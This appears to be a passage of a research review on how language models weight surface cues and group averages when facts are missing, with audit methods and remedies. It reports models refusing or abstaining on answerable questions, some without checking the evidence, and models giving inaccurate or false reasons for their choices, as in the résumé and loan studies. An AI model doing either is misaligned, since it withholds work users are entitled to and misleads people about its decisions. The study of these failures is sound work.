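The closest existing test concerns the client's stated willingness to take risk. Bakshi and colleagues treat the answer as an imperfect cue to a fact that no prompt contains, the client's true willingness. They estimate that 47% of the variation in answers reflects real differences between people, and call this the answer's reliability. The other facts in the profile, such as age and wealth, predict 21% of the variation. The weight that the answer deserves is then

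(reliability − share predicted by other facts) / (1 − share predicted by other facts) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

A one-level change in the answer should therefore move the estimate of the client's true willingness by a third of a level. If the profile contained no other useful facts, the same change should move the estimate by 0.47 of a level, or about 1.4 times as much. In data from real households, this much extra reliance on the answer is justified.

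The models gave the answer far more weight than this even when the other facts were available. Bakshi and colleagues compared each model's normal response to the answer with its response when the prompt said that such answers are very reliable. Without that statement, the response was 96% to 100% as large in five of the seven models, 89% as large in Claude Haiku 5.5 and 77% as large in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under the formula, it should have been 33% as large. By this standard, the recommendations swung 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as they should have.

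This conclusion depends on how much of the change in people's answers was noise. If the 2008 crisis really changed some people's minds, the answer's reliability is above 0.47. At an assumed reliability of 0.8, which is higher than Bakshi and colleagues have seen for any single question of this kind, six models still swung 1.3 to 1.5 times too much, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 was close to the standard. The calculation also assumes that a model's response to a "very reliable" answer shows how true willingness should affect advice, by that model's own judgment.

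Real portfolios offer a rougher comparison. Among American households, a one-level difference in answers went with a 10.4-percentage-point difference in the share held in stocks, after accounting for the other facts. For the same one-level difference, the models' recommended shares differed by 19.5 to 28.5 points. Bakshi and colleagues put little weight on this comparison, because people are slow to adjust their portfolios and some of the gap may reflect good advice.

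### Comparisons with known answers

Which of two rivers is longer can be checked, unlike which portfolio is right for every investor. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open-weight models to compare pairs of things on ten numerical attributes, including river length, country population, chilli pepper heat and the atomic number of elements. In separate requests, they asked the models for the figures. The models would have been right considerably more often if they had compared their own figures.

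Lehmann and colleagues then measured how much the choices also depended on each item's popularity (based on page views), the order in which the question mentioned the items, and how closely each name is associated with words such as "longest" or "shortest". In ordinary data these cues tend to agree with one another and with the right answer, since Mount Everest, for example, is both very famous and very high. So the researchers selected questions in which each cue, and the comparison of the model's own figures, pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, with all 16 combinations of right and wrong equally common.

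They report each cue's influence as a risk ratio:

risk ratio = accuracy when the cue points to the right answer / accuracy when it points to the wrong one

A cue with no influence has a ratio of 1. If a model is right 72% of the time when the more famous item is larger and 60% of the time when it is smaller, the ratio for popularity is 1.2.

| Cue | Risk ratio | How often the cue is right in the original data |
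|---|---|---|
| Order of mention | Near 2 for the smallest Qwen model | 50% |
| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 | 24% to 68%, depending on the attribute |
| Association with size words | About 1.05 to 1.15 | 50% to 68% |

Order was the strongest of these three shortcuts in every model. It has no validity, because Lehmann and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders. Even a model that knows nothing about two rivers has no reason to prefer one because of its position.

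Relying on popularity is more defensible. The more famous country has the larger population in 68% of pairs, so fame is a reasonable guide for a model that doesn't know the populations. For building heights, fame is no better than chance. For chemical elements, it is right only 24% of the time, because light elements such as hydrogen and carbon are the famous ones. A model that knew nothing else about two elements should choose the less famous one.

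The largest models, with 32 billion parameters, relied more on their own numerical estimates when those were reliable and more on the surface cues when the estimates were poor. They tended to follow their estimates when the two numbers were far apart and when the estimates were accurate and consistent across different wordings. The models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did not adjust in this way. This helps explain why the largest models gave better answers even though two of the smaller ones, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, had more accurate estimates than some much bigger models.

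Lehmann and colleagues interpret this as larger models choosing more sensibly between two strategies. But the pattern could look much the same if fame simply shifted the log-odds by a constant amount. Under either explanation, the larger models relied on surface cues mainly when doing so would hurt their accuracy less. Those cues included the order of mention, though, so the larger models didn't always fall back on a valid cue.

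When the three Qwen models could reason before answering, their accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points. In the two larger ones, the influence of all three surface cues became negligible. All ten models are small and old by late-2026 standards, so these effect sizes may not apply to current models.

### Recognising a reliable source and believing it

Newer models can also identify the better cue and still not use it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested models on 500 invented scenarios in which two sources disagree about, for example, a location or a schedule. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. In separate requests, the models had to identify the source with the better record and choose which report to believe. Zhang and colleagues then swapped the two records and kept everything else the same.

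The table shows results for seven of the 13 models on the 300 most closely matched scenarios. The last two columns show how far the models' choices moved, in percentage points.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of changing the order of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
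| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |

Zhang and colleagues don't count either choice as correct because the scenario doesn't establish which report is true, but we can still calculate how much the records should matter if nothing else separates the reports. If there are only two possible answers, a source that is right half the time adds no information, so the report from a source that is right seven times in eight is 87.5% likely to be true. A model that maximizes accuracy should always choose that report. Swapping the records should therefore reverse every choice, as it did for GPT-6 Sol. Even a model that chose each answer as often as it was likely to be true would shift by 75 percentage points.

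The order of the text should have had no effect. Zhang and colleagues varied it independently of when the events happened, so a report's position was no guide to whether it was the more up-to-date one. Yet order shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points, while the sources' records shifted them by less than 1.

Drawing attention to the evidence increased the records' effect on Qwen3.5-27B. In a follow-up with all 500 scenarios, restating the relevant facts raised the effect of swapping the records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Listing the same facts by source made little further difference, but adding a rule about how to weigh them raised the effect to 64.4 points. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly responded to the records in any version, although the rule made its answers depend more on whether two reports came from independent evidence.

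A model's assessment of a cue therefore doesn't reliably show how much the model relies on it. A model might correctly describe household size as a weak predictor of savings and still change its recommendation by 20 points because of it. Similarly, some small models followed hints from sources that the prompt described as useless.

### Do models know how facts go together?

A model could give household size the right weight if it had learned from its training text how savings vary with household size. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) propose more broadly that language models have absorbed the statistical patterns of everyday problems and can generate realistic new ones.

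They had Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, invent about 10,000 problems about predicting one quantity from another, such as weight from calorie intake. It also invented about 10,000 classification problems, such as telling healthy foods from unhealthy ones by their sodium, fat and protein. The classification problems resembled real datasets in several ways. The correlations between their features covered a similar range, and usually only a few features in each problem mattered much.

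Jagadish and colleagues then trained a separate neural network, called ERMI (ecologically rational meta-learned inference), on the invented problems. It learns each new problem from a few examples, and across 15 experiments it predicted people's responses better than several established psychological models. It concentrated its weights most on a single attribute when the attributes in its training problems were ranked by importance. When only the direction of each attribute's effect was known in advance, it weighted the attributes almost equally. This fits the conditions under which one-cue rules tend to work.

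ERMI supports the idea that a language model has a realistic general picture of the world, but judging its reliance on household size requires knowing specifically how much savings fall per person. A population could look realistic in these comparisons whether savings fell by $2,500 or $7,500 per person, although the larger drop would justify falling back on household size much more. The experiments also tested the decisions of a network trained on problems Claude generated, not those of Claude itself. When Jagadish and colleagues used language models directly to predict people's behaviour, the predictions were worse than ERMI's.

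More specific comparisons show that models can misjudge real differences between groups. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) compared the language of lower- and upper-status online communities with models' imitations of it. The models distinguished the groups more clearly when the prompt named the group's status, but they often exaggerated the real differences or did not match their direction. In the survey experiment by Wang, Shan and Ku, by contrast, the models' differences between groups were typically about a fifth as large as the real ones. Neither experiment measured savings or school records, but together they suggest that a model's guesses could exaggerate group differences on one subject and understate them on another.

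A cue can also influence an answer without any apparent guess about the person. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) asked models to infer a user's race from cues such as dialect. OLMo-2 never identified a user as Black from African American Vernacular English, yet the dialect changed its other answers more than it changed those of any other model tested. If the model isn't using dialect to infer something relevant about the user, the formula for missing facts does not justify the change.

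### When an accurate guess is unfair

*Statistical discrimination* means judging someone partly by the average for their group, because group membership predicts something relevant that the decision-maker can't see. A model that lowers its recommendation because large households tend to have less in savings is doing this, even if its estimate of the average is exactly correct.

The formula for missing facts helps show where the fairness problem lies. In the invented rule, household size has a weight of −1 even when the adviser knows the client's savings. That could reflect the household's own needs, since five people usually need more money than one. The additional −1 when the savings are unknown is a guess about them based entirely on other households. With a student's social class, almost all the weight may be such a guess, because class has little direct bearing on what the student can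 do.

The best defence of statistical discrimination is that an adviser who doesn't know a client's savings has to assume something. Assuming everyone has average savings is also a guess based on other people, and in this example it is a worse guess for large households. It would put a household of five 2 points higher in stocks than the average household of that size should be, exposing it to too much risk.

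*Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) describes a medical case where this defence seems strong. Three models decided whether to send a patient with a constant two-week headache, blurred vision and nausea to an emergency room. The prompts differed only in the patient's circumstances. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 23% of patients from "one of the nicer postcodes" to the emergency room, compared with 73% of those who were uninsured or lived in public housing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 63% of patients with private insurance and all the uninsured ones. GPT-5.4-mini showed a smaller difference, from 87% to 100%.

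Gemini's ratings of symptom severity barely changed, staying between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10. Wong suggests that the model assumed poorer patients would have trouble getting other care. In the United States, an uninsured patient may be unable to see a specialist next week, while emergency departments have to treat patients whether or not they can pay. Sending that patient to the emergency room may be right, and doctors often take such circumstances into account.

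When the prompt gave only a ZIP code, Gemini also sent patients from poorer areas to the emergency room more often (75.1%) than those from richer areas (63.7%), across six pairs of neighbourhoods. The other two models showed no reliable difference. The formula gives a rough check on Gemini's 11.4-point gap. If having no access to other care raises the referral rate by 50 points, the largest difference Wong found between stated circumstances, the gap would be justified only if the share of patients without access were about 23 percentage points higher in the poorer areas. Local data on insurance and doctors' appointments could show whether it is.

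The main objection to statistical discrimination is that it harms people who differ from their group's average. Suppose savings in the invented population follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of $20,000 among households of the same size. About 31% of five-person households would then have more savings than the average one-person household, but they would all still get the lower recommendation because of other households' finances. A person can't easily correct such a guess if the model doesn't reveal it, and none of Gemini's 2,100 responses to the ZIP-code prompts mentioned income, cost or location.

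In the medical case, Wong also objects that these symptoms could indicate dangerous pressure inside the skull, so every patient with them needs urgent assessment. If so, access to other care doesn't affect the right answer, and the formula gives the ZIP code zero weight. The patients most at risk from Gemini's inference would then be the richer ones, whom it sent to the emergency room only 58% to 72% of the time, depending on the area.

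The gain in accuracy from guessing can also be very small. Suppose all household sizes from one to five are equally common in the invented population. An adviser who assumes average savings for everyone will typically miss the right stock share by about 8.1 points. Giving household size its correct double weight reduces the typical error only to 8.0 points, because savings vary so much among households of the same size. Knowing the client's actual savings would remove the error. Guessing is therefore much easier to defend when nobody can get the missing fact than when the adviser could ask for it.

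Using group averages can also mean overruling what a person has said. Bakshi and colleagues' warning about unreliable risk answers raised the average recommendation for clients who had refused to take any financial risk from 4% in stocks to 22%. That might be a useful correction for a client who had ticked the wrong box, but if the client meant the answer, the model was replacing their stated wishes with those of a typical investor.

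## How can the fallback be detected and reduced?

The most reliable way to detect the fallback is to change only the cue and measure how much the answer changes. Asking the model is less reliable because models often give the wrong reason for their decisions. Reducing the fallback is harder than detecting it. Models do much better when they have the missing facts, but they rarely ask for the right ones. Declining to answer avoids an unsupported guess, but some models also decline many questions they could have answered. Deleting the cue often fails because other details in the prompt reveal it.

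### Why asking the model isn't enough

The simplest test would be to ask the model which fact mattered most. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) checked how well this works. They gave models from four families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, choices between two options with four attributes each, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. Each option was better on at least one attribute. The model chose an option and named one attribute as the most important to its choice.

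Freedman and Toni estimated the weight of each attribute from choices on 400 problems, then applied the weights to 100 new problems. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute. Suppose safety has a weight of 1.0 and efficacy a weight of 0.8. If drug A is one level better on safety and drug B is two levels better on efficacy, safety contributes 1.0 for A and efficacy contributes 1.6 for B. Efficacy therefore drives the choice of B, even though safety has the larger weight.

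The estimated weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute the models named matched the estimated driver only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches are minor, because two attributes can contribute almost equally. In the quarter of cases where the leading attribute was least clear, the stated and estimated drivers differed 42% of the time, compared with 11% in the quarter where it was clearest.

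Freedman and Toni also examined 314 cases in which the attribute the model named differed from the estimated driver of its choice. Removing the estimated driver from the prompt changed the model's choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the named attribute changed it in only 36.0%. The named attribute often had some influence, but usually less than the estimated driver.

A model can use consistent weights to make choices without being able to report them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to choose products for fictional characters with hidden preferences. Early in training, the weights behind its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reported weights correlated at only about 0.25 with those it was using. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody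 had trained the model to report its weights. Smaller Qwen models trained the same way learned to choose well but not to report accurately. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) found correlations of about 0.5 between reported and actual weights in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and training on accurate reports raised these correlations.

Reading a model's written reasoning has the same weakness. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) varied one detail at a time in applications for jobs, loans and university places. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application said the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit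 for the other.

### An audit that measures the swing

An auditor can measure the fallback without access to the inside of the model:

1. Choose a cue and two realistic values, such as households of one and five. Choose a second cue that should have no effect, such as the colour of the client's folder, as a comparison.
2. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the cue, using several wordings, since Weeber and colleagues found that the way a prompt conveys a fact can change its effect. Discard any pair where the edit changed something else.
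3. Produce each pair at the levels of disclosure that users actually reach. A sample of real prompts will show which facts people tend to include.
4. Run every prompt several times, to separate the cue's effect from ordinary variation between answers.
5. Calculate the swing for each client at each level, and report the averages with their uncertainty.

The size of the fallback is the swing with few facts minus the swing with many. Suppose the average swing across 100 clients is 4 points with eight facts and 9 points with two. The fallback is then 5 points. If the increase has a standard deviation of 12 points across clients, the standard error of the average increase is 12 / √100 = 1.2 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 2.6 to 7.4 points.

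The sample size here is the number of clients, because answers about the same client are related. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, handled the same problem in a test of scientific questions by drawing 10,000 random resamples of whole questions, keeping all of a model's answers to each question together. An auditor can resample clients in the same way. When the prompt gives only household size, all clients share the same prompts, so the uncertainty has to be estimated from different wordings and repeated runs.

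For yes-or-no decisions, Arcuschin and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares how many decisions change in each direction. Suppose that, in 1,000 pairs, adding the cue turns 60 rejections into approvals and 30 approvals into rejections. The approval rate rises by 3 percentage points, and the test statistic is (60 − 30) / √(60 + 30) = 3.2. If the cue had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in fewer than one in 500 tests. An auditor who tests 20 cues should require stronger evidence for each one, such as a probability below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which this result would still meet.

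Testing many cues on many inputs takes a lot of model requests. Arcuschin and colleagues started with about 200 inputs, doubled the number at each stage, and dropped cues that were unlikely to show an effect. This cut the number of requests by about a third.

The audit shows whether a cue gains influence, but judging whether the gain is excessive still requires data on real households.

### Asking for the missing fact

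The obvious remedy is for the model to ask for the missing information. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Questions to Decisions* with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. Before submitting a plan, the model could question a simulated "operator" who knew facts missing from the records.

Some of the hidden facts changed the best plan, while others only sounded as if they would. In one task with two vehicles, the first had to return by 10:00 and the second by 10:40, but only the first deadline affected the best plan. Tang and colleagues used optimisation software to identify such irrelevant "twins", so they could tell whether a model was looking for useful facts or just collecting any it could find.

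| Model | Questions per task | First plans that were unworkable | Decisive facts learned | Irrelevant twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable. They could solve most of the problems once they had the facts, but they failed to gather those facts themselves. Asking more questions wasn't enough. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions and learned 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the twins.

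The tasks were harder than an ordinary conversation because a rule limited the operator to answering questions about specific things. "Any other constraints?" got no useful reply, though an investor could answer it.

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator, and after a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact needed to correct it. The operator could still reject the plan, though, and GPT-6.1 Sol's share of unworkable plans fell from 58% to 42% after up to two revisions. An investor usually can't tell immediately that a recommended portfolio is unsuitable, so a model giving financial advice has less chance to recover from a missing fact.

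Tang and colleagues measure a question's value by its *regret*, the worst loss that could follow from the safest decision made without the answer. Suppose an investor should hold 30% in stocks if they need the money soon and 70% if they don't. Without knowing which, the safest recommendation is 50%, which could be wrong by 20 points. If job security only moves the right share between 48% and 52%, the safest recommendation without knowing it is wrong by at most 2 points, so the model should first ask when the investor needs the money.

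The best question also depends on what information the model already has. In the task with two vehicles, on a scale where 1 is an unworkable plan, the 10:00 deadline had a regret of 0.353 when the model had only the records. Once the model had the other hidden facts, the regret was 0.007.

Models often don't ask for missing information. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, real requests that lacked important information. The models asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11% of cases. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) suggests that missing facts are easy to overlook because nothing in the prompt marks them, whereas an ambiguous request contains its competing meanings. The model can assume a value for a missing fact without saying so.

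Newer models ask the user questions somewhat more often, but often about requirements the user has already stated. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Across all models, 24% of questions concerned a requirement the user had left out, and 53% concerned one the user had already stated.

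Training can teach models to ask for missing information. Zhang, Bao and their team trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model by rewarding questions that revealed missing information. The trained model obtained missing information on more than 88% of vague requests and didn't ask unnecessary questions when the request was complete. But asking takes time and computing power. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying an unclear goal would raise agents' success rate by about 15 percentage points, but that when the goal was missing altogether, agents would process about 17,800 more tokens per task.

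A model can also state its assumption and let the user correct it. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that most GPT and Claude models usually did this on everyday tasks, whereas Qwen's and Google's models often filled gaps silently. How a model handles missing information may be hard to change by prompting. When Song and colleagues told Gemma 4 31B to use its least common way of handling missing information, its use of that approach rose only from 1.6% to 11.6%. The same instruction made no difference in a smaller Gemma model.

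### Declining to decide

If the model can't get the missing fact, it could decline to recommend anything. But it may choose an option such as "none of the above" without knowing what is missing. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing a necessary condition from finance exam questions.

The paper reports that models did worse when conditions were missing, but its results don't consistently show this. On the English questions, all five general-purpose models scored 8 to 13 points higher with conditions missing. These scores are hard to interpret because a model could earn credit by guessing. One revised question asked how far a bond's yield would fall but didn't give enough information to work it out, and an answer of 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point) still counted as correct.

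A second test is more informative. Dai and colleagues replaced the supposedly correct option with "none of the above" and checked whether the model's explanation identified the missing condition, since otherwise the model can't tell the user which fact to add. GPT-OSS-120B chose "none of the above" for 89.1% of the English questions but identified what was missing in only 20.7%. The best of the eight models in this comparison, a small financial model called Fin-R1-7B, did so in 42.5%.

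A hiring study comes closer to testing the fallback. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of résumés written for the same job. In some pairs, the candidates were equally qualified and differed substantively only in signals of race or gender, such as a name or a professional award, so the right response was to decline to choose. In others, one candidate was clearly better. The table shows how often some of the models declined to choose for software engineering jobs.

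| Model | Declined when candidates were equal | Declined when one was better |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 6% |

Llama 3.3 70B seldom chose between equal candidates, but it also failed to choose in about a quarter of the cases that had a right answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on both kinds of case, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Results varied by job, and GPT-5 declined to choose between equally qualified nurse practitioners only 84% of the time. When models chose between equals, they sometimes wrote that the candidates were equally qualified and then gave a false reason for the choice, such as better formatting.

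Models from late 2026 still differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer. Wilcox and colleagues gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of the questions even when the right answer was available, while ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never did. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically clear for just two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each. The models therefore differed mostly in their general tendency to abstain.

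A model can also decline to answer instead of looking for the answer. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents on questions about satellite images. On questions that involved recognising something in an image, GPT-6 Astra reported insufficient evidence in 38.8% of its attempts, mostly without viewing an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, yet Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

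Less drastically, a model giving financial advice could make one recommendation for investors who need the money within five years and another for everyone else. The user would still get useful advice and would learn which missing fact matters.

### Supplying the fact that matters most

An app can require users to fill in a short form instead of relying on the model to ask questions. Tang and colleagues tested something similar on 24 of their tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When the operator put every hidden fact in its first message, one or two of the 24 first plans were unworkable, compared with 14 to 16 when the model had to ask.

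People won't fill in a form that covers everything, so its designer has to choose the facts most likely to change the decision. A fact can greatly affect the outcome without changing the decision. In one Ask2Decide task, a company had to choose a blend of ingredients for its sweets. The true price of glucose syrup reduced the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but left the best blend unchanged. The true price of maltose changed the best blend, so the form should ask for the price of maltose.

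In Balasubramanian's experiment on investment advice, stating only the client's risk tolerance reduced the influence of identity about as much as stating several other facts. But GPT-4o already relies too heavily on stated risk tolerance, so a form that asks only about it could replace one dominant cue with another. The form should also ask when the client needs the money and how large a loss they could afford.

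### Restating the facts and reasoning in writing

When the user has supplied the facts but the model gives them too little weight, repeating the key facts just before the question can restore some of their influence, as Liu and Liu found with long company reports. But a restatement that includes household size and leaves out spending could make the problem worse. Web search is less useful here, because it can't find a client's private finances.

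Written reasoning has mixed effects. It almost eliminated the influence of surface cues when the larger Qwen models compared rivers and mountains, but in Bogdan's experiment it made models more likely to give definite answers to questions that had none.

Reasoning before answering may make a model's account of its decision more accurate. In three of Freedman and Toni's four model families, models that reasoned first more often named the attribute estimated to have driven their decision. This held for all three kinds of decision, and for GPT-5-nano's software choices the match rate rose from 37% to 55%. The fourth family, Ministral, became less accurate on all three, though its reasoning version was a separately trained model. More accurate reports would make the fallback easier to notice, but they don't show that the cue has lost influence. Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions shifted with religion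 even though it wrote out its reasoning.

### Removing the cue

Deleting household size from the prompt, which seems the simplest remedy, works only if nothing else in the prompt reveals how many people live with the investor. School fees, a large grocery bill or a search for a four-bedroom flat all suggest a larger household. A detail that reveals a deleted cue is called a *proxy*.

Suppose a model recommends 10 points less in stocks for a large household than for a small one when the prompt states the size. The size is then deleted, but one investor mentions school fees. If the model treats that investor as 90% likely to have a large household and an otherwise similar investor as 20% likely, and averages its advice accordingly, the remaining gap is

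10 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 7 points

Deleting the cue would remove less than a third of its effect. The model doesn't have to infer household size explicitly, because it may have learned to associate school fees directly with cautious advice.

The best evidence for this problem is indirect. Most of the gender difference that Choukhmane and colleagues found in financial advice came from what people wrote, so deleting a gender label would not remove that part. In the résumé study, models were generally worse at declining to choose between equal candidates when awards and memberships, rather than names, signalled race or gender, so an employer that hid only the names would leave the stronger signal in place.

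An auditor can check whether removing household size works by taking real prompts from large and small households, deleting every direct mention of it, and comparing the recommendations the two groups get. A remaining gap could come from proxies for household size or from real differences in finances, so the auditor should compare investors with similar finances.

Removing a cue makes most sense when it should not affect the decision, as with an applicant's religion in a loan decision. Deleting household size from a prompt with few other facts could make the advice less accurate. Adding the family's monthly spending would reduce the model's need to rely on household size.
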